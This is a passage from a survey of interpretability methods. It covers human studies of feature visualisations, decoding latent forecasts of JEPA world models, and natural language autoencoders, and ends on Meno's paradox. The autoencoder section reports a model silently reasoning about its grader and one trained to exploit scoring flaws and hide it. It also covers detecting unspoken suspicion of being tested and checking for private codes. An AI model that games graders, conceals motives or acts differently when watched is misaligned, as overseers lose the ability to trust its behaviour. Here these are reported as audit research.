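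Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, confirmed this by keeping the references the same but using slightly less extreme test photographs, drawn from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores fell sharply with real references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. The units people understood best in the easy version weren't reliably the ones they understood in the harder version.

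The two-choice format inflates scores in another way. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the high-activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for units of the network ResNet-50 and 54% for units of a vision transformer. Apparently they used the references to see what the unit doesn't respond to, then rejected the test image that looked like them.

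Because the size of this effect depends on the network, it can reverse a comparison between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer scored 80%, but the transformer's score is higher after each network's baseline is subtracted. The advantage of real images over synthetic ones is more reliable, because Borowski and colleagues found it within a single network. It also persisted when participants saw one high-activating reference and no low-activating ones, so they could not answer by elimination.

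### Covering part of an image

The main argument for synthetic images is that they isolate causes. If they do, they should help most when someone has to predict the effect of changing an image, which choosing between two different photographs doesn't test. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made both test images from the same photograph, one that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel. They covered part of each copy with a square patch, placing one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy still activated the channel more strongly. Someone who knows that the channel responds to a dog's eye, and not to the whole face, should be able to tell which patch lowers the activation more.

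Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs blurred except for the important patch, or a mixture of real and synthetic images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Every kind of reference helped a little, and none helped significantly more than another. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores. Participants could do fairly well without understanding the channel, because a rule that always keeps the main object visible is right 63% of the time, as is one that covers the more uniform region.

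This result is evidence against the causal argument, though it is less decisive than the first experiment's evidence against synthetic images as a general aid. Photographs no longer helped more than synthetic images in this task, and a patch of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters. People also did better when the two patches differed more in their effects on the activation. But the study tested the kind of question that synthetic images were supposed to help with most, and they helped only as much as photographs did.

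Fel and colleagues ran a similar test of MACO to see whether better synthetic images would help more. They recruited 191 participants and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each participant saw 57 pairs of covered images, from 19 classes and three networks. The pairs were shown with synthetic references from the 2017 method, with references from one of two versions of MACO, or with no references. The second version makes parts of the picture transparent if they had little effect on the optimisation.

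Fel and colleagues also had to change where they placed the patches. In a pilot with 42 people, the harmless patch often covered the background, and people given no references were right 83% of the time. In the main study, the harmless patch covered a different object or another part of the same object.

Both versions of MACO beat the 2017 method, which didn't differ significantly from showing no references. MACO without transparency multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no references. For example, that would raise a 60% chance of being right to about 79%. Adding transparency gave no significant further benefit.

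The study shows that how researchers build a synthetic image greatly affects its usefulness. It doesn't show that MACO's images are better than photographs, because no group saw photographs. The study also tested only units in the output layer, where each stands for a class such as peacock or broccoli. A recognisable picture of broccoli makes a broccoli unit much easier to interpret, but an intermediate channel may not correspond to anything so familiar.

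### What the maximum leaves open

The experiments measure how much people learn from synthetic images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network processes these images as it processes photographs. They used the output units of GoogLeNet because each one represents a known class. For each class, they made a synthetic image with the 2017 method, recorded its activations in every earlier layer, and correlated these with the activations for photographs of the class. They scaled the correlations so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

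Through the first two thirds of the layers, the result was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat had no more in common with a photographed cat than a photographed airplane or pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images don't explain how a network processes natural ones.

Some dissimilarity is expected, since an image that isolates a cause leaves out the sofa and carpet that appear with a real cat. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as colour and texture. But a useful picture of a cat should still share ears and paws with real cats, and the similarity was near zero even in some of the middle layers, which researchers believe detect parts of objects. Failing this sanity check makes a method suspect, though a method could still be misleading if it passed.

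Geirhos and colleagues' theoretical result applies to any method that relies on maximising an activation, however good its pictures are. Suppose an inspector knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest values, and that those values are 1 and 0. The inspector could ignore the pictures, predict 0.5 for every new image, and never be wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no way of using the pictures can guarantee a smaller error.

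Very different units can share the same two pictures for their highest and lowest activations. Suppose two channels both reach 1 for the same drooping ear and 0 for the same blank wall, but a brown sock on a washing line activates one at 0.95 and the other at 0.05. An inspector who sees only the two pictures must make the same prediction about the sock for both channels, so it will be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them. The inspector can't even reliably tell whether the sock's activation is closer to 0 or 1.

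The inspector gains little from knowing that the unit belongs to a trained neural network, or that its function is convex or always increases with its inputs. The guarantee improves only if the inspector knows much more, for example that the function is a straight line in a single variable. If the inspector knows that the activation can change only slowly from one image to another, they can tell which end of the range a new image's activation is closer to, but they still can't predict its value.

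The theorem concerns what pictures can guarantee, so they may still often be informative. Participants in the experiments beat chance, so the units they saw must have been more regular than the worst case. But the theorem implies that the pictures alone can't establish this regularity, so an inspector who relies on it is making an assumption about the unit. Photographs have the same limitation, because knowing an unconstrained function's values at a few inputs doesn't determine its values at others.

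Geirhos and colleagues also showed that people can build networks whose feature visualisations are misleading. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always showing them with real examples.

### Larger models and newer units

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether better networks than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, have units that are easier to understand. They might, because a larger network has room to give each concept its own unit, and a more accurate one might rely on the same things people do. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, using the easy version of the two-choice task. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images.

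Neither size nor training data made units easier to interpret, and the most recent architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Real images were again more helpful than synthetic ones. Synthetic images helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial changes, but photographs were still far better. That improvement would be expected if such training reduces the invisible noise that the optimiser can use. Interpretability varied much more between units within a network than between networks.

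That study examined single neurons and channels, many of which are polysemantic. Researchers now mostly study sparse autoencoder features. Colin and colleagues tested whether these features are easier to interpret in newer models. They compared two vision transformers trained on labelled photographs with four foundation models, which are trained more broadly and serve as a base for many tasks. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature was active.

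The researchers dropped the two-choice format so that participants could not answer by elimination. Some participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Clicking a spot with the photograph's average activation scores 50 and clicking the peak scores 100, whether the feature is active in one small area or across the whole scene. Other participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. The table shows results from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

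| Model | Training | Location score | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

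All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the conventional model of the same size. People understood a feature better when it was active in a small, definite region than when it was spread over a scene. How well a model classified or segmented images didn't predict how well people understood its features. These correlations are suggestive at most, because they come from only six models.

The confidence ratings are more troubling for anyone who inspects models by looking at examples, because people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for both location and agreement. Inspectors therefore can't treat their own confidence as a sign that they have understood a feature.

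Every participant saw synthetic and real images together, so we can't tell from the study what each kind contributed. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller user study that used only real images, run mainly to check whether a language model could stand in for human judges. Participants looked at five bird photographs that strongly activated a sparse autoencoder feature. Each photograph was divided into a grid of 16 patches, each labelled as low, medium or high activation. Participants wrote down what they thought the feature responded to, then predicted the patch labels for ten new photographs, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random.

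The study covered two features, one for bare branches and one for water, and 16 of its 21 participants gave usable answers. Most of them identified the branches and the water, but they were much less successful at predicting activations. Their predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. The language model, which worked from written captions of the patches, reached 0.66 and 0.88. Its scores for individual photographs had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, but with 14 photographs the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

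Naming a feature was easier than predicting when it would be active, even with clear examples and labels that showed where to look. One participant noticed the branches and the area around the bird, and suggested that the feature might have to do with the bird's habitat or size. The feature wasn't active in six of the test photographs, and only 7 of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions of the features than the other nine did.

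## Decoding a latent prediction into an image or a text

Selected and synthetic examples are inputs, so an inspector can link them to a latent quantity by running the model on them. A predicted representation has no input of its own, so the inspector has to start from the vector and decode it into a picture or a sentence.

### Why a latent forecast leaves nothing to look at

The Push-T planner belongs to a family of models called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA has an encoder, which turns an input into vectors, and a predictor, which uses the vectors of one part of the input to forecast those of another. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. During training, the researchers hid patches of a clip $y$ to make a masked clip $x$, and minimised

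$$\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

over the hidden patches. Here $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\Delta$ marks which patches are missing. $\bar{E}$ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly, which helps to stop the encoder from giving every clip the same vectors. The loss adds up absolute differences between vectors, so pixels go into the model but none come out.

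A model that forecasts pixels has to place every leaf on a tree, even though the earlier frames don't determine where the leaves will be. Predicting in latent space is meant to avoid this. As *V-JEPA 2* explains, it lets the encoder keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and ignore the rest. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) therefore argues that researchers should judge such a representation by whether it captures what matters for future states, not by whether it can regenerate the image.

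Nobody can check a latent prediction by eye. Liu (2026) points out in *Probing the Latent World* that researchers can compare the output of a model that generates pixels with the real scene, whereas a JEPA has no built-in way to turn its vectors back into something they can inspect. They can train a separate decoder to do this, or search for real inputs whose vectors lie near the predicted one.

### V-JEPA 2's frame decoder

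For robot control, Meta's researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. It predicts the next frame's vectors from past frames and the arm's movements. These vectors form a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers at each position, or 360,448 numbers in all. The robot plans the same way as the Push-T model, without decoding anything, so only people inspecting the predictions use the decoder.

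The decoder $D$ is a separate network. The researchers passed frames from the robot videos through the frozen encoder and trained $D$ to minimise the squared difference between its picture and the real frame:

$$\min_D \; \mathbb{E}\, \lVert D(E(x)) - x \rVert_2^2$$

The decoder is deliberately simple to make it more useful for interpretation. It draws each frame separately, so it can't use neighbouring frames to make a jerky forecast look smooth. It also uses no random sampling, so the same vectors always give the same picture.

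Under a squared-error loss, the decoder's best output for a vector is the average of all the frames that the encoder maps to it. For example, if the encoder discards the positions of a tree's leaves, that average shows a smooth green patch in their place. Blur can therefore mean that the vector lacks a detail, but it can also mean that the decoder is too small to draw it. The V-JEPA 2 paper attributes the blurry backgrounds in its reconstructions partly to the decoder's low capacity.

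The researchers displayed the results in three rows. The top row shows real frames of a robot moving a cup. The middle row shows the images the decoder produces from the encoder's vectors for those frames. The bottom row shows decoded forecasts from V-JEPA 2-AC, which received only the first frame and the true sequence of actions, and used each forecast to make the next. In these forecasts, the arm moves and the shelf stays where it is, but by the last frame the cup is slightly too low. The researchers interpret this as prediction error that builds up over the sequence.

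That is probably right, but the picture alone doesn't establish it, because the decoder learned from the encoder's outputs and the researchers then applied it unchanged to the predictor's. A decoder that generally misplaced cups would produce the same mistake. The middle row helps check for this by showing what the decoder draws from the real frame at the same moment. Even so, the predicted vector may represent a scene in which the cup is lower, or it may not match any scene. If it doesn't match any scene, the decoder's training didn't determine what it should draw.

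Forecasts of this second kind can easily arise when the future is uncertain. Suppose three futures are equally likely and have the vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. A predictor that minimises the expected sum of absolute differences outputs the median of each coordinate, which gives $(0,0,0)$, a vector that matches none of the three futures. The decoder would still turn it into a picture, and that picture might look ordinary.

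Comparing two reconstructions avoids some of this difficulty. Meta's researchers ran V-JEPA 2-AC twice with the same arm movements, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. In the decoded frames, the cup moves with the closed gripper but stays in place when the gripper is open. Because the same deterministic decoder produced both sequences, the difference between them can only come from the model's predictions. This difference is therefore better evidence than either sequence alone that the model distinguishes a held cup from a free one.

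Accurate reconstructions don't show that a planner can use the decoded information. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders on the frozen vectors of two JEPAs, including LeWorldModel, the model behind the Push-T example. LeWorldModel's decoder reconstructed held-out frames more accurately as it trained, including in a task where an agent must walk from one room to another. But LeWorldModel's planning in that task failed in every run at all but the shortest of five distances.

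### Retrieving a real frame instead

Researchers can also use the forecast as the query in a nearest-neighbour search. Barbeau and colleagues did this to test whether their planner, LAGO, still forecasts correctly when an instruction is reworded. LAGO's predictor can take an instruction such as "put the moka pot on the stove" and forecast the vector of the finished scene. For each rewording, they searched about nine real frames, which showed tasks in the same scene finished or half finished, for the one closest to the forecast. They counted the forecast as correct if that frame showed the right task completed.

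LAGO's forecasts were always correct with the original instructions. Over 289 rewordings, they were correct 79.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. For the rewordings furthest from the original, such as "lift the espresso pot and rest it on the burner", they were correct 56.9% of the time. Training on more captioned video raised the overall score to 89.7%, and enlarging the model as well raised it to 94.6%. When Barbeau and colleagues searched with the vector of the real final frame instead of a forecast, they found the right frame every time. Like the middle row of the V-JEPA 2 display, this control shows that the errors came from the forecasts, not from the method of displaying them.

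Every retrieved frame is real, so retrieval can't invent pixels. The search also measures the distance between the forecast and the nearest frame, which helps reveal a forecast that matches no scene. But a vague forecast can pass a test with nine candidate frames, since it only has to be closer to the right frame than to the others. The nearest frame may also be a poor match, or show details such as shadows that the forecast doesn't specify.

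### Moving one number at a time

An inspector can also use a decoder to see how changing a vector changes the picture. In a latent traversal, the inspector varies one number in the vector in even steps, holds the others fixed, and decodes the vector at each step. If a square grows across the resulting row of pictures, that number seems to represent size.

Traversals suit autoencoders, in which the encoder and decoder learn together. *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) uses them to show a specialist which features of an image a classifier relies on, such as the shape of a lung in an X-ray. It also explains why changing one number in a traversal may alter several properties at once. A standard model of this kind can mix the true factors by a linear transformation and predict just as well. Taeb and colleagues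 prove that their method avoids this mixing under certain assumptions about how the data arise.

Researchers often publish traversals without checking what other people learn from them. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) devised a test of this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. A participant sees a target picture, a second picture and a set of sliders, one for each number in the latent vector. Moving a slider changes the second picture immediately. The participant has to make the two pictures match, and may give up after a set time. Someone who knows what each slider does should be able to set them one after another.

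The main experiment compared three models with five sliders each. One used the true factors behind the data, such as a shape's size, rotation and position. Another was a plain autoencoder, which researchers expect to tangle these factors together. The third was a variational autoencoder, whose training usually separates them somewhat. Fifteen online workers tried all three models on simple shapes, and another fifteen tried them on curves made from a line and a wave. The table shows how often the workers reached a 90% match.

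| Model | Shapes | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| True factors | 75% | 83% |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 63% |
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

A more conventional test did not separate the models. Participants saw a picture and had to say whether one hidden number was low, medium or high, using either traversals or sorted examples. No difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the curves, people given sorted examples scored higher for the plain autoencoder (81%) than for the true factors (65%). In interviews, participants described matching the pictures by eye without working out what the number meant. Some questions were also unfair even though the factor was clear. For example, a rotation close to zero looks the same as one close to a full turn, so participants could not tell "low" from "high".

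Participants can also pass the interactive test without understanding the model, by adjusting sliders and watching the match score. Several did this with the plain autoencoder, but it was slow. Ross and colleagues also considered whether the clearer models were easier only because they could produce fewer pictures, leaving less to search through. In a further experiment with handwritten digits, people completed more of the questions for one model than for another (73% against 62%), even though the first model reproduced the digits more accurately, which implies that it could produce a wider range of pictures.

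The method is hard to apply to a model like V-JEPA 2. Ross and colleagues tested five or ten sliders and expected people to struggle with many tens of them, but a single V-JEPA 2 frame would need 360,448. A JEPA also lacks the built-in decoder that their models had, so one must be added, and the sliders would partly show people how that decoder behaves.

### How a reconstruction comes to contain too much

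Suppose a robot lab's videos vary in the brightness of the table, $a$, and of the wall behind it, $b$. Rescale both so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The same lamps light the table and the wall, so the two values correlate at 0.9. Now suppose the encoder's vector records only the table. A decoder that minimises squared error will learn to draw the wall at its average brightness for a table of that brightness. If the relationship is linear, this is

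$$\hat{b} = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a] = 0.9\,a$$

When the table is at 2, the decoder draws the wall at 1.8. If a black cloth covers the wall, making its true value −1, the encoder still produces the same vector and the decoder draws the same bright wall.

An inspector would probably not notice that the vector does not record the wall's brightness. Over ordinary frames, the wall's brightness in the reconstructions correlates with its real brightness at 0.9, so the reconstructions seem to confirm that the vector records it. The wall would not look blurred either, because averaging many brightnesses gives a single brightness, whereas averaging many leaf positions gives a smear.

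A decoder that samples from the plausible pictures, as image generators do, would draw the wall differently each time. If the two values are normally distributed, the wall's brightness would vary around 1.8 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$. Each picture would look realistic, but the mean squared error would double, from 0.19 to 0.38. A single picture, whether decoded or retrieved, wouldn't show that the prediction doesn't determine the wall's brightness. Several samples side by side would, because the wall would change while the table stayed the same. Several retrieved frames would too, because real frames with a table near 2 have walls mostly between 0.9 and 2.7.

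When the attached model produces a good description, nobody can tell how much of it came from the vector and how much from the model. Liu calls this the attribution problem, and it also affects the image generators that Fel and colleagues avoided. Liu instead sorted V-JEPA 2's vectors into eight clusters and tested whether different kinds of action fell into different clusters. They did, but the differences were small, and knowing the cluster gave at most 0.117 bits of information about the kind of action. This method adds little outside knowledge, but it yields only a cluster number. As Liu acknowledges, someone must still look at the inputs in a cluster to find out what it means.

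### Convincing pictures from brain scans

Neuroscientists have had the same problem when they try to reconstruct what a person is looking at. One model translates the person's brain activity into image features, and an image generator turns the features into a picture. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) examines two methods that guide the generator with text-related features. The resulting pictures looked plausible and showed roughly the right kind of thing, but didn't accurately reflect what the person had seen.

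The study traces this partly to the data. The photographs in the widely used test collection weren't very diverse, and their features fell into clusters. A method could therefore do well by identifying the cluster and leaving the generator to supply a typical picture. For instance, if the person saw a giraffe by a fence, the method might detect only "giraffe" and the generator would add a savanna.

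*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, explains why the usual scores may miss the fault. Ratings of realism mostly measure the generator. A picture of a typical giraffe is enough to identify the right photograph when the others show airplanes and pizzas. Researchers have even obtained convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by generating many pictures and keeping the best.

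The review recommends a recovery check, in which researchers give the generator the true features of a known image and see whether it reproduces that image. If it doesn't, no improvement in decoding brain activity can make the reconstructions faithful. Text-guided methods failed this check because they produced images that had similar subjects to the originals but looked different. The middle row of the V-JEPA 2 display is a recovery check for its frame decoder. Passing shows that the decoder works when the vector is good, but a decoder that passes can still invent details that a poor vector lacks. Inspectors therefore also need to see what the decoder produces from vectors that contain no information about the scene.

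### Turning activations into sentences

A decoder can also produce text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used to examine its Claude models before release. Researchers had already trained language models to describe activations, but they needed examples with known right answers. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need such examples, because it tests a description by trying to rebuild the activation from it.

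It consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation vector $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$, to describe it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between this vector and the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2 \right]$$

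where $AV$ is the verbaliser and $AR$ is the reconstructor. To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\, \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.5 and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15, the score is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$.

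The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since each input text has a target vector. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. For the openly available models, the researchers had it write several descriptions of the same activation and rewarded those that led to better reconstructions.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable, and at first the verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. So the researchers first trained both models on passages of text that another Claude model had summarised, and later added a penalty to keep the descriptions readable. The early training gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The early training also affected the content of the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had asked the summarising model what a language model "must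 be 'thinking about'" at the end of the passage, and they admit that this introduced biases they hadn't studied carefully.

The two models could have developed a private code, using word choice to carry information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

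The descriptions have led researchers to discoveries they could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one such conversation, Russian appeared in the descriptions even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the user's message. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

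### What the sentences get wrong

Many details in the descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this on ordinary texts by having a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and check them against the text that the target model was processing. The verbaliser receives only the activation, not that text.

Claims about the general subject were true more often than claims about names, and claims about specific details, such as quotations, were true least often. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser correctly identified the subject but also named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the subject.

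Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred. The researchers described the activations at each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often the claims about the final token had already appeared. They now give more weight to repeated claims. This is sensible, but the descriptions aren't independent evidence. The same verbaliser writes them all about neighbouring activations, so a claim can recur without being true, just as the decoder in the robot lab would draw the wall at 1.8 in every frame of a video.

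Finally, they deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an irrelevant one. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

These tests cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Inspectors are often more interested in claims about the model, such as whether it suspects it is being tested. The evidence for these claims was indirect. On 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, the descriptions indicated such a suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 tests the model never mentioned it. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it about the same. The measure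 therefore responds to relevant differences between prompts, but it doesn't show how strong the model's suspicion is. In one test, the descriptions indicated less suspicion than the model had openly expressed.

### Why a good reconstruction can rest on false sentences

The loss scores a whole description by the vector reconstructed from it, so a false sentence is rewarded if it moves that vector closer to the original activation. Suppose an activation has a value of 1 along a direction for the Joseon dynasty and 0 along a direction for King Jungjong, who ruled during the dynasty but doesn't appear in the text. Without any description, the reconstructor outputs $(0, 0)$, and the squared error is 1. If the verbaliser writes that the text mentions King Jungjong, the reconstructor outputs $(0.8, 0.2)$, because it has learned that texts about him are mostly about the dynasty. The error falls to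 $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. The false sentence therefore removes 92% of the error, though a true sentence about the dynasty could have removed all of it.

Other false sentences remain because they don't affect the reconstruction and so don't lower the score. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 also leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and the correct details may lie in that part. During training, the reconstructions improved but the proportion of false claims stayed roughly the same, which fits this explanation.

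A high score doesn't guarantee that the description is complete, either. The reconstructor is a language model and can fill in details that usually go with a subject, much as the frame decoder filled in the wall. No one can tell which part of an activation led the verbaliser to write a given sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the verbaliser may draw its own inferences and describe things the activation doesn't contain. They recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming any hypothesis by other means. In one case they also edited a description, rebuilt the activation from it and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

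The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Anthropic nevertheless uses the method in audits before it releases a model. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions indicated that the model was reasoning about how a grader would judge its work, although it hadn't written anything about this. The researchers also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to exploit flaws in the system scoring its answers and to hide that behavior. An AI auditor with access to the descriptions was able to discover the motive without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use the descriptions in future audits to check whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so.

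## How familiar examples can teach something new

A decoded frame, a verbaliser's paragraph and a row of spaniel photographs have to make sense to the person looking at them, and that person can only use the concepts they have. This seems to limit what any example can teach. Put as an argument:

1. An inspector understands only familiar concepts.
2. The inspector understands examples through those concepts.
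3. Therefore, examples can't teach the inspector anything new.

If the argument were sound, inspectors would find in the pictures only what they already knew. They would miss anything unexpected that a network had learned, which is often what they most want to know.

### Meno's question

The argument descends from one in Plato's *Meno*. After Meno admits that he can't say what virtue is, Socrates proposes that they look for it together. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he knows nothing about it. Even if Socrates finds it, Meno asks, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people can't inquire into what they know, because they have no need to, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to inquire about.

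Socrates responds by drawing a square and asking a slave boy who has never studied geometry to find a square with twice the area. The square has a side of 2 and an area of 4, so the boy needs an area of 8. He doubles the side, which gives 16, then tries a side of 3, which gives 9. After more questioning, he sees that a square built on the diagonal of the original has the right area. Socrates concludes that the boy has recollected something his soul knew before birth.

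Few readers now accept this conclusion. Haslanger points out in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry* that the boy may have acquired the knowledge on the spot by reasoning about beliefs he already held. Recollection may also leave the problem unsolved, since we can still ask how the soul learned geometry in its earlier life.

The philosopher Gail Fine finds a simpler answer in the same scene. According to a review of her book *The Possibility of Inquiry* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks Meno's questions are unanswerable only for someone in a "cognitive blank", who has no relevant beliefs. The boy didn't know the answer, but he correctly believed that a square has four equal sides, and beliefs like this were enough for him to see that 16 and 9 were wrong. Fine gives another example in the 3:16AM interview *All You Wanted to Know About Plato on Meno's Paradox*. Someone who merely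 believes that virtue is beneficial and that certain people are virtuous can use those beliefs to investigate what virtue is.

The reviewer doubts that Fine's answer is Plato's whole answer, because Meno seems to have distinguished knowledge from true belief before the conversation began. Fine's answer could still be correct even if it isn't Plato's, and it suits inspectors well. They can start with only a suspicion about what a channel represents, such as that it has something to do with dogs. Unlike Meno, they can also recognise a good reading by predicting the channel's value on a new image and then running the network.

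### A new fact, a new combination, a new concept

The argument's conclusion rules out "anything new", but information can be new in different ways, and the premises don't exclude all of them.

An inspector can learn a new fact about a model through concepts they already understand. The statement "This channel responds to floppy ears" uses only familiar concepts, but nobody knew it was true until someone examined the channel. In the same way, you can learn that your neighbour is a dentist when you already know what a dentist is.

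An inspector can also learn a new combination of old concepts. *TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that was very good at telling malicious software from ordinary code. The network relied mainly on whether the comments in the code were grammatical, because people who write malware tend to leave comments out or write them badly. Everyone involved understood grammar and malware but hadn't thought to connect them.

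An inspector who never acquired another concept would still not run out of things to learn, because familiar concepts can be combined in so many ways. With three yes-or-no concepts, such as "floppy ear", "grass" and "indoors", there are $2^3 = 8$ ways to describe an image. Each description either activates a unit or doesn't, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules for when the unit activates. With ten concepts there are 1,024 descriptions and $2^{1024}$ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

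A new concept is harder to account for, because the inspector has no word or idea for what the unit responds to, and no short combination of familiar ideas matches it. The first premise is a problem only in this case. It is false if it means that people never acquire concepts, since everyone who understands prime numbers once didn't. It could also mean that people understand only the concepts they have at the time, which is true but leaves open that an example might give them a new one. Experiments can test whether examples from a model do this. One such experiment tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from a chess program.

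There is also no sharp boundary between a combination of ideas and a single concept. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, so its definition combines older ideas. After enough practice, people use the idea of a prime without spelling out the definition.

### Four numbers and a rule

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum used a number game to study how people can pick one rule out of many from only a few examples. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees one or more numbers that the program accepts and has to judge which others it would accept.

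Eight people played, rating 30 test numbers for each set of examples. When they saw only 16, they rated most numbers fairly similarly, and numbers that seemed related, such as 8 or 17, slightly higher. When they saw 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. When they saw 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, their ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples, dropping below 0.5 about two or three numbers beyond them.

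Logic alone doesn't explain the second result. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 are also even numbers, and numbers below 80. Tenenbaum's explanation starts from a set of hypotheses, each of which is a set of numbers that the program might accept. Before seeing any examples, the player gives each hypothesis $h$ a prior probability $p(h)$. After seeing a set $X$ of $n$ examples, the player updates by Bayes' rule:

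$$p(h \mid X) = \frac{p(X \mid h)\, p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(X \mid h')\, p(h')}$$

The likelihood $p(X \mid h)$ is the probability of seeing these examples if $h$ is correct. If the program draws each example at random from the numbers it accepts, then

$$p(X \mid h) = \begin{cases} 1/|h|^n & \text{if every example is in } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $|h|$ is the number of members of $h$. Tenenbaum calls the consequence the size principle: among hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones are more likely, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

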